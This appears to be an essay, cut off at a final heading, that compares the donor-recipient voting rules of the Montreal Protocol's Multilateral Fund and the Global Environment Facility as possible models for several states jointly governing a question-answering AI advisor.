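# Equal donor-recipient boards and double-majority voting in global funds as models for governing a shared AI advisor

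## What is a shared AI advisor, and what would it mean for an outside state to have a say in it?

A few international funds let countries that pay little or nothing share control over money that other countries supply. The oldest is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, which helps developing countries give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The other well-known ones are the Global Environment Facility (GEF) and the Green Climate Fund. The voting rules of these funds stop donors from outvoting recipients. It is an open question whether such rules could do the same for a very capable AI system that several states own together, because no such arrangement exists.

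An AI advisor here means an AI system more capable than human experts that answers questions and gives advice but does not act in the world itself. It does not send messages, move money or operate machines, and the person who asked decides what to do with the answer. The consortium is the hypothetical group of states that would jointly fund and govern the advisor. Contributors are states that supply money, computing power or technology. A non-contributing state takes part in the consortium, or is affected by it, without supplying a material share of these resources.

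AI safety researchers have long discussed systems of this kind under the name "oracle AI". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines an oracle as a system that only answers questions, so it can influence the world only through its user. Whoever controls the users, the questions and the answers therefore controls most of the system's effects. One safety measure in the article is to restrict the output further, for example to "yes" or "no". In a consortium, the governing board would set such limits. It would also have to decide who may ask questions, which questions the advisor must refuse, who sees the answers, whose questions go first when computing time is short, and when to publish an answer that matters to everybody.

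### An answer from December 2026

Anthropic and its rival OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two American companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, so human experts had worked on these problems without solving them. The companies reported the findings to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the results and kept their methods secret.

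Everyone else learned much less. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency did not specify which cryptographic systems the discoveries affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Its guidance gave at most a hint by telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

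A central bank in a country with no AI laboratory of its own, for example, would have known roughly what to do, since the companies said that the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, and US agencies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". It would not have known how exposed its present systems were. The secrecy may well have been right, because publishing the details would have helped attackers before defenders could act. But the central bank would also have had no part in deciding who got that information and when. The companies named only the US government as a partner in that decision.

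Many answers raise no such difficulty. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof as computer-checkable code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that independent mathematicians announced a day later that they had verified it. Any country can use that result without having a say in the advisor. A say matters most for answers that somebody has a reason to hold back, and for questions that nobody else would think to ask on a poor country's behalf.

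Most states could not come close to affording a paid share in a frontier AI advisor. Building one takes specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and people who know how to train such systems, and few countries have all of these in quantity. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, suggests which states join expensive international technology projects, since its seven members are all large economies. The European Union carries 45.6 percent of the cost and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States 9.1 percent each, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Africa's own effort is at a much earlier stage. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that the African Development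 Bank and the UN Development Programme are only now putting their joint AI initiative into practice, beginning with five countries. Even in international talks about AI, only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant collaborations, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Poorer states could contribute something other than money, such as local data or test questions written by native speakers, which show how well a system works in their languages. These would be useful but only a small part of the total cost.

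### Access, voice, vote and veto

"Having a say" can mean at least four things, and a state can have one of them without the others.

Access means that a state's own officials and scientists can put questions to the advisor and get answers as good as those the contributors get, even if the state has no seat on a board. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, one of several published plans for an international AI project, would reserve voting power for a coalition of democracies and promise major benefits to the countries outside it. But access alone may not be enough. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the work of a UN scientific panel, reports substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and safety protections that users can bypass more easily in some of them. A ministry also needs expertise and relevant data to do much with the answers.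 And if a state has only access, the contributors can withdraw it whenever they choose.

A voice is the right to see the papers, to speak before the decision and, ideally, to put items on the agenda. The United Nations already offers all states a voice on AI in general through a forum discussed in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Setting the agenda can matter more than speaking. The UN will review its Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology, in 2027. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the outcome may depend on a procedural decision about the review's scope that almost nobody is watching.

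How much influence a vote gives a state depends on the power of the body in which it is cast. In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote and a majority decides. Forethought notes that powerful states expected to lose there, so they made sure its resolutions would not be binding. A similar assembly for an AI advisor would let its members express their views through votes, but those votes would not decide how the advisor is governed.

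A veto lets one member stop a proposal alone, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. This power to block differs from a power to initiate, which is the ability to carry a proposal that would otherwise fail. A state with a veto still needs allies to pass its own proposals.

How much a veto protects a state depends on what happens when the board makes no decision. Suppose a contributor wants to ask the advisor how to break the encryption of a neighbour's banks. If every sensitive question needs the board's approval, the neighbour can veto the request. If the advisor answers anything the board has not forbidden, the neighbour has to get the board to ban the question, and the contributor can veto the ban. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed its default in this way for rulings in trade disputes, which now take effect unless the members agree by consensus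 to reject them.

### The voting rules, in a consortium of ten

A hypothetical consortium of ten states, all with a seat on the board, can illustrate most of the relevant rules. State A pays 50 percent of the advisor's cost, B pays 25 percent, C 15 percent and D 10 percent. The other six states pay nothing.

Under consensus, the board adopts a proposal without a vote if no member formally objects. This is slightly looser than unanimity, which requires every member to vote in favour, because a member with doubts can let a proposal through by staying silent. A simple majority needs more than half of the votes. A supermajority needs a larger fraction, often two-thirds. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, in this example one for each percent of the money. A rule of separate majorities splits the members into groups, here those who pay and those who do not, and requires a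 proposal to win a majority in each. A blocking minority is the smallest group whose opposition defeats a proposal.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Blocking minority | Can the four contributors pass a proposal alone? | Can the six others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any of the ten | Any one state | No | No |
| Simple majority | 6 of 10 states | 5 states | No | Yes |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 7 of 10 states | 4 states | No | No |
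| Weighted, more than half | More than 50 of 100 votes | A alone | Yes | No |
| Weighted, 85 percent | 85 of 100 votes | A alone, or B alone | Yes | No |
| Separate majorities | 3 of 4 contributors and 4 of 6 others | 2 contributors, or 3 others | No | No |

Under a simple majority, six states that pay nothing could commit the money of the four that pay, so large contributors rarely accept that rule for anything expensive. Weighting votes by contribution prevents this, but it leaves the six with no influence on the outcome, even when they all oppose a proposal.

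A member's power depends on the threshold for a decision as much as on its share of the votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, requires 85 percent of votes to amend its rules or change members' quotas, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block such a change alone. Under the same rule, State C in our example could not block a change alone, because it has exactly 15 percent and the other states could still reach 85 percent without it. Some weighted bodies reduce the gap between members by also giving each one the same number of "basic votes". At the IMF these make up about 5 percent of all votes. The same 5 percent among our ten states would leave the six non-contributing states with 3 percent between them. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank's insurer of foreign investments, goes much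 further and adds "parity votes" so that developed and developing countries, as groups, have equal totals.

Separate majorities are one form of double majority, a rule under which a proposal must win two separate counts. Another form counts the same members twice, using different measures. In the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on EU law, most proposals from the European Commission need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. At least four members must oppose a proposal to block it on population, so the three largest cannot do so alone. If our consortium required a majority of states and a majority of the money, neither the payers nor the non-payers could pass anything alone, just as with separate majorities. But it would take five non-payers to block a proposal in a count of all ten states, compared with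 three when they vote as a separate group.

Boards with many members often group countries into constituencies that share one seat. At the IMF, small members jointly elect a director who holds their combined votes, and World Bank directors may not split the votes they hold. If the six non-contributing states shared two seats, three states to a seat, and each seat's representative voted as two of the three states wished, a state that disagreed with both its partners would have its own representative vote against its position.

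### Who pays and who bears the consequences

Contributors want control in proportion to what they pay. They may also have security reasons for keeping some answers to themselves, and the richest might manage without partners. According to Forethought's summary of the research on voting rules, weighted votes make it easier to get powerful states to join but leave weaker members more open to exploitation. Unanimity protects weaker members but slows decisions. The strictest rules usually apply to money, security or changes to the founding treaty. An AI advisor involves both money and security, so its contributors would probably press hard for vetoes.

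States that don't contribute still bear the consequences. Schoemaker observes that the cost of adapting to technical standards falls on those who did not write them. Similarly, after the encryption warnings of December 2026, banks everywhere have to replace vulnerable systems, whether or not their governments had any part in handling the discovery. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) carries a Reuters report of the same complaint about AI rules as a whole. A state's contribution is a poor measure of what it stands to lose. Yet allocating votes by contribution would leave non-contributing states without a vote, while equal votes would require contributors to let others direct an expensive and possibly dangerous machine.

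Donors to the three environmental funds have accepted something in between. The Multilateral Fund and the Green Climate Fund give donors and recipients equal numbers of seats, while the GEF counts countries and contributions separately when it votes. Two of the three have used these rules since the early 1990s, long enough to see how they held up when the two sides disagreed and money was at stake.

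These funds distribute grants, however, and none of them runs a technology. A board that regrets a grant can refuse the next one, but it could not take back an advisor's answer, because anyone who has read the answer can copy it. A fund's board can work through a list of projects at a few meetings a year. An advisor might receive thousands of questions a day, so its board could vote only on general rules for staff or software to apply. Donors also hand their money over to a fund, whereas the computers that run an AI advisor would stand on some state's territory, and that state could still shut them down after losing a vote.

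## How do donors and recipients share control of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund?

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers. These chemicals thin the ozone in the upper atmosphere, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Developing countries used little of them at the time, and the treaty let them increase their use for some years before limits applied. China and India still did not join. Both expected to supply refrigerators to a very large number of households, and CFCs were the cheap way to do it. The resulting growth in CFC use could have offset much of the reduction in rich countries.

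China and India set terms for joining the Protocol. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the switch to substitutes, and that the countries receiving the money should help decide how to spend it. Several donors would have preferred to send the money through the World Bank, where votes follow shareholdings. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a separate fund with its own governing committee, and the World Bank became one of the agencies that carry out its projects. The fund started work on an interim basis in January 1991 with $160 million for three years, and the parties agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined. China joined that year and India the next.

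Developing countries got half the control of the fund because the donors needed China and India to join the treaty. Both countries also had a reason to settle, since the treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. But the parties wrote the rule for developing countries as a group, so Lesotho, which could never have threatened the ozone layer, has the same formal rights under it as China.

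The London meeting also changed how the parties vote on the treaty's limits. Changes to the limits on chemicals already covered take effect without each country ratifying them, so a country can be bound by a limit it opposed. Under the 1987 text, if consensus failed, such a change needed two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The heaviest users could therefore block any tightening, while countries that used very little could do so only if they made up more than a third of the votes. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities, requiring two-thirds of the votes overall, including a majority of the developing-country group and a majority of the rest. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*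 (2003) prints both versions. The parties adopted the new test for decisions about the fund as well.

### Who counts as a recipient, and who pays

Recipients are called Article 5 countries, after the treaty article that gives developing countries extra time to comply. To qualify, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person per year, either when the treaty took effect for it or at some time before 1999, so the division between donors and recipients still reflects conditions in the 1990s.

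The two groups on the fund's Executive Committee are often called donors and recipients, which is roughly right, but a country's group depends on its status under the treaty, regardless of its current wealth. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Article 5 members in 2025 included China, Bahrain and Kyrgyzstan. The Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19*, which lists the members for 2026, puts Kuwait in the Article 5 group and Kazakhstan in the other, with the United States, Japan and France, although Kuwait is considerably richer per person than Kazakhstan.

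Only the non-Article 5 countries have to pay into the fund, though the treaty encourages others to contribute. Each pays in proportion to its share on the United Nations scale of assessments, the formula that divides the UN's own budget among its members, mostly according to national income. The parties negotiate the fund's total every three years, in what is called a replenishment, but they do not have to negotiate each country's share.

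This worked well for the fund's first two decades. In *The Multilateral Fund*, a presentation to the committee then designing the Green Climate Fund, Reed (2011), an official of the Multilateral Fund's secretariat, said the fund had received more than 97 percent of the money pledged. Reed said this record gave both sides confidence, because the fund could plan three years ahead and expect the money to arrive. Donors keep some direct control because they may spend up to a fifth of their contributions on their own projects with particular recipients, if the Executive Committee approves.

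### The Executive Committee

The committee has 14 members, seven from each group, and each group chooses its own members. The Article 5 countries divide their seats by region. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have two each, and the seventh rotates among those regions and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Kyrgyzstan held the rotating seat in 2025. In 2026 it went to Latin America, which had Brazil, Cuba and Mexico on the committee. Terms last one year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* also provide for the fund to pay the travel costs of Article 5 members, some of whom might otherwise be unable to attend.

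Most of the nearly 150 recipients are not on the committee in any given year. If they took strict turns, each would serve about one year in twenty-one, but some serve in consecutive years. Cuba and Lesotho served in both 2025 and 2026, as did the donors Belgium, Japan and the United States. A country without a seat depends on members from its region to speak for it. Even members may not argue for their own projects, Reed notes. The agencies that carry out the projects present them.

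The chair alternates every year between donors and recipients, and the vice-chair always comes from the other group. Lesotho's representative was vice-chair in 2025 under an Italian chair, and became chair in 2026 with an Australian vice-chair. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee*, drawn up for the interim fund, the secretariat prepares the provisional agenda in agreement with the chair and vice-chair, so a recipient always helps decide what the committee discusses.

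The committee draws up the fund's budget and divides it among the agencies. It writes the criteria that decide which projects qualify, approves every project costing more than $500,000, and hears complaints from Article 5 countries about decisions on smaller ones. It also nominates the head of the secretariat. Some of its most important decisions are technical. In June 2025, it settled how to estimate the largest amount of a country's hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) use that can qualify for funding (Multilateral Fund, *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully*, 2025). HFCs are refrigerants that replaced many of the ozone-destroying chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. The method of calculation could matter more to a country with a large refrigeration industry than any single grant.

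The committee could not examine every request from scratch. By mid-2011 it had granted 6,327 project approvals, or roughly a hundred per meeting at three meetings a year. The secretariat checks each request against the committee's guidelines and past decisions before the members see it. Reed estimated that these reviews had saved almost $2 billion, at a time when the fund had approved $2.6 billion in total. Even if the secretariat counted its own savings generously, its 13 professional staff effectively made many of the decisions. The committee influenced them by writing the guidelines and choosing their chief.

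The Meeting of the Parties, not the committee, decides how much money the fund gets, and all 198 parties can take part in that meeting.

### How the votes add up

The committee must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 members and a majority of the others. When all 14 members vote, at least ten must vote in favour, including at least four from each group.

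| Article 5 members (for–against) | Other members (for–against) | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–1 | 4–3 | 10 of 14 | Passes |
| 5–2 | 4–3 | 9 of 14 | Fails, short of two-thirds |
| 7–0 | 3–4 | 10 of 14 | Fails, no majority among the others |
| 4–3 | 7–0 | 11 of 14 | Passes |
| 7–0 | 3–2, with two abstaining | 10 of 12 | Passes |

Any four members of the same group, or any five members overall, can therefore block a decision. Passing one is harder, because even if all seven donors or all seven recipients agree, they still need four votes from the other group. No single recipient has a veto, and four recipients who side with the donors can outvote the other three.

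When all 14 members vote, the requirement for separate majorities changes the result only if one group is unanimous and exactly three members of the other join it. In every other case, the two-thirds threshold alone would give the same result, because neither group has more than half of the seats. The equal number of seats therefore provides most of the recipients' protection on the committee.

In the Meeting of the Parties, by contrast, the recipients (Article 5 countries) make up more than two-thirds of the 198 parties. They could set the size of a replenishment by themselves if the decision did not also require a separate majority of donors.

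"Present and voting" means casting a vote for or against, so abstentions are not counted. Four donors can block a proposal if they all vote against it. If two of them abstain instead, perhaps to avoid offending the recipients, the donors split three to two in favour and the proposal passes with ten votes out of twelve, as the last row of the table shows. A member that wants to block a proposal therefore has to vote against it openly.

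### A rule that nobody has used

Nobody appears to have tested these voting rules in a real vote. Reed described the members as having equal voting rights, but added that "decisions have always been taken by consensus", a statement that covers the committee's first twenty years. More recent evidence about the treaty as a whole comes from a dispute that had little to do with donors and recipients.

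In November 2025 the parties could not fill all the seats on the committee that examines possible breaches of the treaty, because the Eastern European group had not agreed on a candidate. The group was divided partly over whether it included Central Asian countries, as Kazakhstan and its neighbours insisted it always had. The parties called an extraordinary meeting for July 2026 to settle the matter. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), Megumi Seki, the head of the treaty's secretariat, hoped to avoid a vote, which would have been the first under the Montreal Protocol. The meeting began almost an hour late while delegates kept talking. Uzbekistan, which had offered another candidate, gave way, the group agreed on Azerbaijan, and the parties approved the list by acclamation.

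The explicit statement about the Executive Committee covers only the years up to 2011. A later vote there is possible but would be surprising, because the parties went to great trouble to avoid a vote over a single committee seat. When they met in Kigali in November 2026 and could not agree on how to support new atmospheric monitoring stations, they took no decision.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* page describes the voting rule's purpose as making sure that neither donors nor recipients dominate. No vote is on record, but the rule can still serve this purpose if members work out in advance who would win one. A donor that knows it could never get four recipients to support a proposal has a reason to change the proposal before presenting it. Consensus also lets a single member hold up a decision, which the formal rule does not, though the others can end the delay by calling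 a vote. It is hard to say how much of the recipients' influence comes from the rule and how much from the habit of agreeing, which might not survive in a body whose members trusted each other less.

### What recipients have won and lost

The 2026 arguments give some idea of what recipients can get. Most took place among all the parties rather than in the Executive Committee, but both groups decide by consensus in practice.

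Recipients did well when they wanted to keep existing arrangements. The treaty's secretariat was running short of money for meetings, so it suggested either holding the mid-year working group online or holding the main meeting only every second year. Australia supported meeting every two years, and Japan and New Zealand were open to change. India, backed by more than a dozen other developing countries, objected that online meetings would shut out poorer delegations and that important decisions would pile up. In Kigali the parties agreed to much smaller changes, mainly a 2027 trial of a four-day working group instead of a five-day one.

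A proposal from Canada, the European Union and several other donors met similar resistance. It would have tightened the licensing of trade in controlled chemicals and had the secretariat publish the names of countries that had not reported their data on time. India said that publishing names could be seen as punitive, and others wanted any new measures to stay voluntary. The African Group's own proposal on illegal trade asked for help with tracking and training. The parties agreed on neither proposal and put the subject off for another year, so the recipients avoided a new burden without getting the help.

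They did worse when they needed a new decision. In July 2026 Cuba asked the parties to tell the Executive Committee to consider the special needs of countries that use very small amounts of these chemicals when it reviews its cost guidelines in 2028. Such countries still have to train technicians and customs officers, so their costs do not shrink in proportion to their use. Grenada, Bahrain and Lesotho supported the request. The EU, Canada and the United States opposed it, arguing mainly that the expert report behind it was not meant as a basis for instructing the committee. The parties did not reach consensus. When the item came up again in the closing session, Cuba's delegate was not available, and the parties closed the item. Small countries got only an estimate of what meeting their needs might cost.

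Recipients do not always agree with one another, either. In the same talks, China questioned grouping countries by how much they consume and opposed special methods for individual countries. The small users, meanwhile, were asking for more attention to those differences. The voting rule protects the Article 5 countries only as a group, so a small island state that disagrees with China and India has no extra protection against them.

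### The money for 2027–2029

The hardest argument of the year was over the replenishment. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that Article 5 countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion over the three years. Donors wanted estimates based on what countries actually consume instead of the maximum the treaty allows them, and the United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". Many recipients thought the estimates omitted items such as digital tools and the disposal of old refrigerants. After a week of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a list of further calculations for the panel, and the revised range was only slightly lower, at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from Kigali.

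The parties settled on $695 million on 7 November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier contributions. The total is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate, and the new money is less than a third of that estimate. The total is 28 percent below the record $965 million for 2024–2026, though well above the $540 million for 2021–2023.

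Many delegates said that the $695 million did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), but the Ozone Secretariat described the support as adequate. The donors had a reasonable argument, since about half of the 2024–2026 budget had also been carried over, and a fund that keeps ending its three-year periods with hundreds of millions unspent may have been asking for too much. But the unspent money may still have been needed, because the pandemic caused much of the earlier carry-over and slow projects can also delay spending. On the available evidence, the donors were probably right that the fund could not have spent $1.2 billion in three years, though $695 million will probably leave some useful work undone, as the recipients feared.

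The voting rule did little to help recipients, whichever side had the better case. They could have refused the $695 million, but the fund would then have received no new money. Blocking had worked for India in the dispute over the meetings because no decision meant no change. Without a new replenishment, however, the fund's balance runs down.

### What the fund has achieved

By July 2011 the fund's projects had permanently ended the use of about 255,000 tonnes a year of ozone-destroying chemicals in developing countries, and the production of about 193,000 tonnes a year, both weighted by how much damage each chemical does. Reed put compliance with the treaty's limits at 99 percent. Most of the money went out as grants, and larger national programmes received theirs in instalments, with penalties for countries that missed their targets. The committee had applied those penalties only 5 times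 in 586 instalments. Recipients held half of the committee's seats, but the high rate of compliance suggests that penalties were rare because there was little to punish, not because the committee was lenient.

MOPAN is a network of 19 donor countries that assesses the organisations they pay for. Its *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) found that the fund had met, or was on course to meet, the vast majority of its targets, and that parties "with very different priorities" had managed to negotiate an elaborate set of rules and keep revising it. It also found that some projects were late, evaluations were not critical enough, and outsiders could barely follow the fund's documents. A more serious worry was the recent discovery of large unexplained emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that was supposed to be gone, which cast doubt on whether all of the reductions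 had lasted. The donors' assessment was still favourable overall, even though they pay for the fund and have only half of the seats on its board.

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-destroying substances worldwide. The fund now also supports cuts in HFCs, which the parties added to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) briefing. HFC production and consumption in Article 5 countries started to fall in 2023.

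The voting rule was only one reason for this success. Industry found substitutes for most uses, the treaty set a clear timetable, and its trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed outside. The rule probably helped most at the beginning, by bringing in countries that would not have accepted limits set and funded entirely by others. Control was also easier to share because both sides wanted the chemicals gone and could judge a project by the tonnes it eliminated, so their remaining disagreements were mostly about price.

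## How does the Global Environment Facility's double-weighted majority work?

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for projects in developing countries on climate change, biodiversity, international waters, land degradation and hazardous chemicals. Donors have pledged it about $25 billion since the early 1990s. A formal vote counts the members twice, once by number of countries and once by the money they have paid in. The governments that designed this rule had the Multilateral Fund as a model, but they did not copy its equal split between donors and recipients.

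### A pilot inside the World Bank

In September 1989 France offered the World Bank 900 million francs over three years for environmental projects, and Germany quickly supported the idea. According to *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility* (Sjoberg 1999), a history that the GEF itself published, 27 delegations, nine from developing countries, agreed in November 1990 on a three-year pilot with about $1 billion. Finance ministries dominated the talks and wanted quick decisions with few formal rules. The World Bank held the money, ran the daily business, called the meetings and carried out most of the investment projects, with two UN agencies as partners.

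A country had to contribute at least 4 million special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account), or more than $5 million, to take part. The founders saw this fee as a mark of equality, because a fund in which every country paid would not divide its members into donors and recipients, but for a poor country it was simply the cost of joining.

Developing countries objected to the World Bank's dominance and to contributors' control of the money. They also disliked that the pilot covered only global problems, since many worried more about dirty water and eroding soil. Forty-one of them called in June 1991 for a separate Green Fund, run "on the basis of equitable representation" of donors and developing countries, but the donors refused to create one.

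But the donors also needed developing countries to join the treaties being negotiated on climate change and biodiversity, which would achieve little without them. The donors wanted the GEF to handle the money for both treaties. In May 1992 the negotiators of both treaties accepted the GEF, but only provisionally and on condition that its members restructured it. The members had already agreed in April that neither one vote per country nor votes based purely on contribution would be acceptable. In December they dropped the entry fee.

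### How the negotiators arrived at two counts

At a meeting in Rome in March 1993, most donors wanted a single count that added basic votes to votes for contributions. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, wanted one vote per country, regardless of contributions. Two months later in Beijing, the developing countries switched to supporting a double majority. They had realised that weighted votes gave donors a reason to contribute more, and that a bigger fund was worth some loss of influence as long as the weighted votes did not dominate.

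An example shows why they preferred two counts to the donors' single total. Suppose that 40 of today's 186 members had contributed all the money. If basic votes and contribution votes each made up half of the total, the 40 would have 50 percent of the total from their contribution votes and almost 11 percent from their basic votes, enough to reach a 60 percent threshold on their own. With two separate counts, they would have all of the contributions but make up only 22 percent of the members, so they would fall short in the count of members.

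Developing countries then argued for a threshold of a simple majority in each count, while donors proposed between 60 and 75 percent. With today's membership, the options would work out as follows.

| Threshold in each count | Countries needed to pass | Countries needed to block | Share of contributions needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 94 | 93 | 50 percent |
| 60 percent | 112 | 75 | More than 40 percent |
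| 75 percent | 140 | 47 | More than 25 percent |

A higher threshold makes decisions easier to block, including for a minority of poor countries. The developing countries still asked for the lowest threshold, presumably because they expected to win most one-country-one-vote counts and worried more about a few donors blocking projects than about needing to block anything themselves.

The negotiations collapsed in Cartagena in December 1993, after France and Germany could not pledge the amounts they had planned. In Geneva three months later, one negotiator for each bloc met with the GEF's chairman, Mohamed El-Ashry, who wrote a two-page compromise. It set the threshold at 60 percent and gave developing countries half of the seats on a new Council. Twenty-six countries, eight of them developing, then pledged about $2 billion. Sjoberg found that developing countries' delegates were fairly satisfied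 with the decision-making system. Some of the donors' delegates were pleased, and others were convinced that they had given away too much.

### Thirty-two seats for 186 countries

All members sit in an Assembly that meets every four years, but the Council makes most decisions. It meets twice a year to approve projects, set policies and oversee the budget, and it appoints the chief executive. Developing countries hold 16 of its 32 seats, developed countries hold 14, and the countries of central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union hold two.

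Each Council seat represents almost six countries on average. For example, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea share one. The countries in such a constituency choose their Council member by agreement, and if they cannot agree, the current member stays on. This could leave a small country with a representative it no longer wants.

In a formal vote, however, the member can cast each country's vote separately. The founding document, reproduced with later changes in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), allows this. A member who represents six countries, four in favour of a proposal and two against, can cast four votes for it and two against, which a World Bank director could not do. The Council's latest rules of procedure (GEF, 2024) require a roll call and a public record of how the member voted for each country,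 so a government can check whether its representative followed its instructions.

The number of seats, which the negotiators fought over for months, has no effect on the outcome of a formal vote. Splitting a constituency of six countries into two would give those countries a second speaker but no extra votes. Seats do matter for most other purposes. Any member can add an item to the agenda with two weeks' notice. Any four members can bring a project back to the Council if they think it breaks the GEF's policies. Between meetings, the chief executive can send out a proposal that takes effect if nobody objects, and a single objection postpones it to the next meeting.

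### What a formal vote requires

Under paragraph 26 of the founding document, the Council decides by consensus. If the members and the chair have made "all practicable efforts" and still cannot agree on a matter of substance, any member may require a formal vote.

To pass, a proposal needs a double-weighted majority, meaning the support of 60 percent of the participating countries and of countries that together have made 60 percent of all contributions. The GEF's *Organization* page lists 186 members, so at least 112 must vote in favour, and any 75 can block a proposal by withholding their support.

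Countries can block a proposal without voting against it. Both percentages are calculated from the total, not from the votes cast, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. If 100 countries supported a proposal, 20 opposed it and 66 abstained, it would fail despite a five-to-one majority among those that took a side. On the Multilateral Fund's committee, by contrast, abstentions are left out of the calculation. The GEF's rule makes blocking easier for countries that would rather not oppose a donor openly, but it also makes proposals harder to pass when many governments have sent no instructions.

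In the first count, each of the 186 countries has one vote, so a country that has never contributed has the same weight as the United States. The second count is weighted by contributions, so non-contributing countries have no weight in it, even together. They can block a proposal in the first count if 75 of them vote against it, but they cannot pass one without the support of donors that account for 60 percent of the money.

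Seventy-five countries is a large number to organise against a proposal. In 2004, the World Bank's two directors for sub-Saharan Africa together represented 46 countries. If all 46 opposed a GEF proposal, they would still need 29 others to block it.

The first count also includes the donors. If all 40 contributors in the earlier example supported a proposal, they would need only 72 of the other 146 countries, slightly less than half. If the GEF required separate majorities, as the Multilateral Fund does, they would need at least 74. The gap widens as more countries contribute. With 60 contributors in favour, 52 of the remaining 126 countries, about 41 percent, would be enough. The GEF's rule therefore protects non-contributing states well only while they are a large majority of the members.

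Some poorer countries also contribute. In October and November 2025, India paid $4.69 million and South Africa 24.6 million rand. But these sums add very little voting weight. The old entry fee of 4 million special drawing rights would be about 0.02 percent of everything donors have pledged so far. A country would need to give roughly $240 million to reach one percent of the money paid in.

Changing the voting rule requires amending the founding document, which a double-weighted majority cannot do. An amendment needs consensus in the Assembly, on the Council's recommendation, and then the approval of the World Bank and the two UN agencies. Any participating country, whether or not it has contributed money, could therefore in principle block donors from increasing the weight that contributions carry in a vote.

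### Which donors could block a decision?

Only contributions that a donor has actually paid count towards its vote. According to the World Bank's *GEF Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025), donors had pledged the equivalent of $24.9 billion by September 2025 and had paid all but about $1.2 billion of it. Based on the $23.7 billion paid, a proposal would need the support of donors who had contributed about $14.2 billion to pass, and donors who had contributed more than about $9.5 billion could block it.

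No donor comes close to being able to block a decision alone. To do so, a donor would have had to give almost twice the $5.33 billion total of the eighth replenishment, the largest in the GEF's history.

Judging by the 1994 pledges, a blocking group can be small. The United States promised $430 million of the $2 billion, or 21.5 percent, and Japan slightly less. Germany promised $240 million and France $143 million. If only the 1994 pledges had counted, the United States and Japan could have blocked any decision together. With Germany and France, they would have had just over 60 percent of the money, enough to win the count by contributions without the other 22 contributors. Shares have changed since then, and blocking a decision today probably takes at least three of the largest donors, still far fewer than the 75 countries needed to block one in the count by country.

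Smaller donors have less power than the phrase "donor control" suggests. Denmark and Switzerland each pledged more than their assessed share in 1994, but each still had little weight in the count by contributions and counted as only one country in the count by number of participants.

Because contributions accumulate, a donor's past payments still count toward its voting weight after it stops paying. IISD's *GEF-9 Replenishment Represents Renewed Confidence in Multilateralism* reports $3.9 billion in initial pledges for the 2026 replenishment. A country that had given 10 percent of the money before that round and then skipped it would still account for about 8.6 percent of the total once the others had paid. A new donor would need years of large contributions to catch up. The founders rewarded countries for what they had already given, so the votes can lag well behind the GEF's current finances.

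### Ten years without a vote, and probably more

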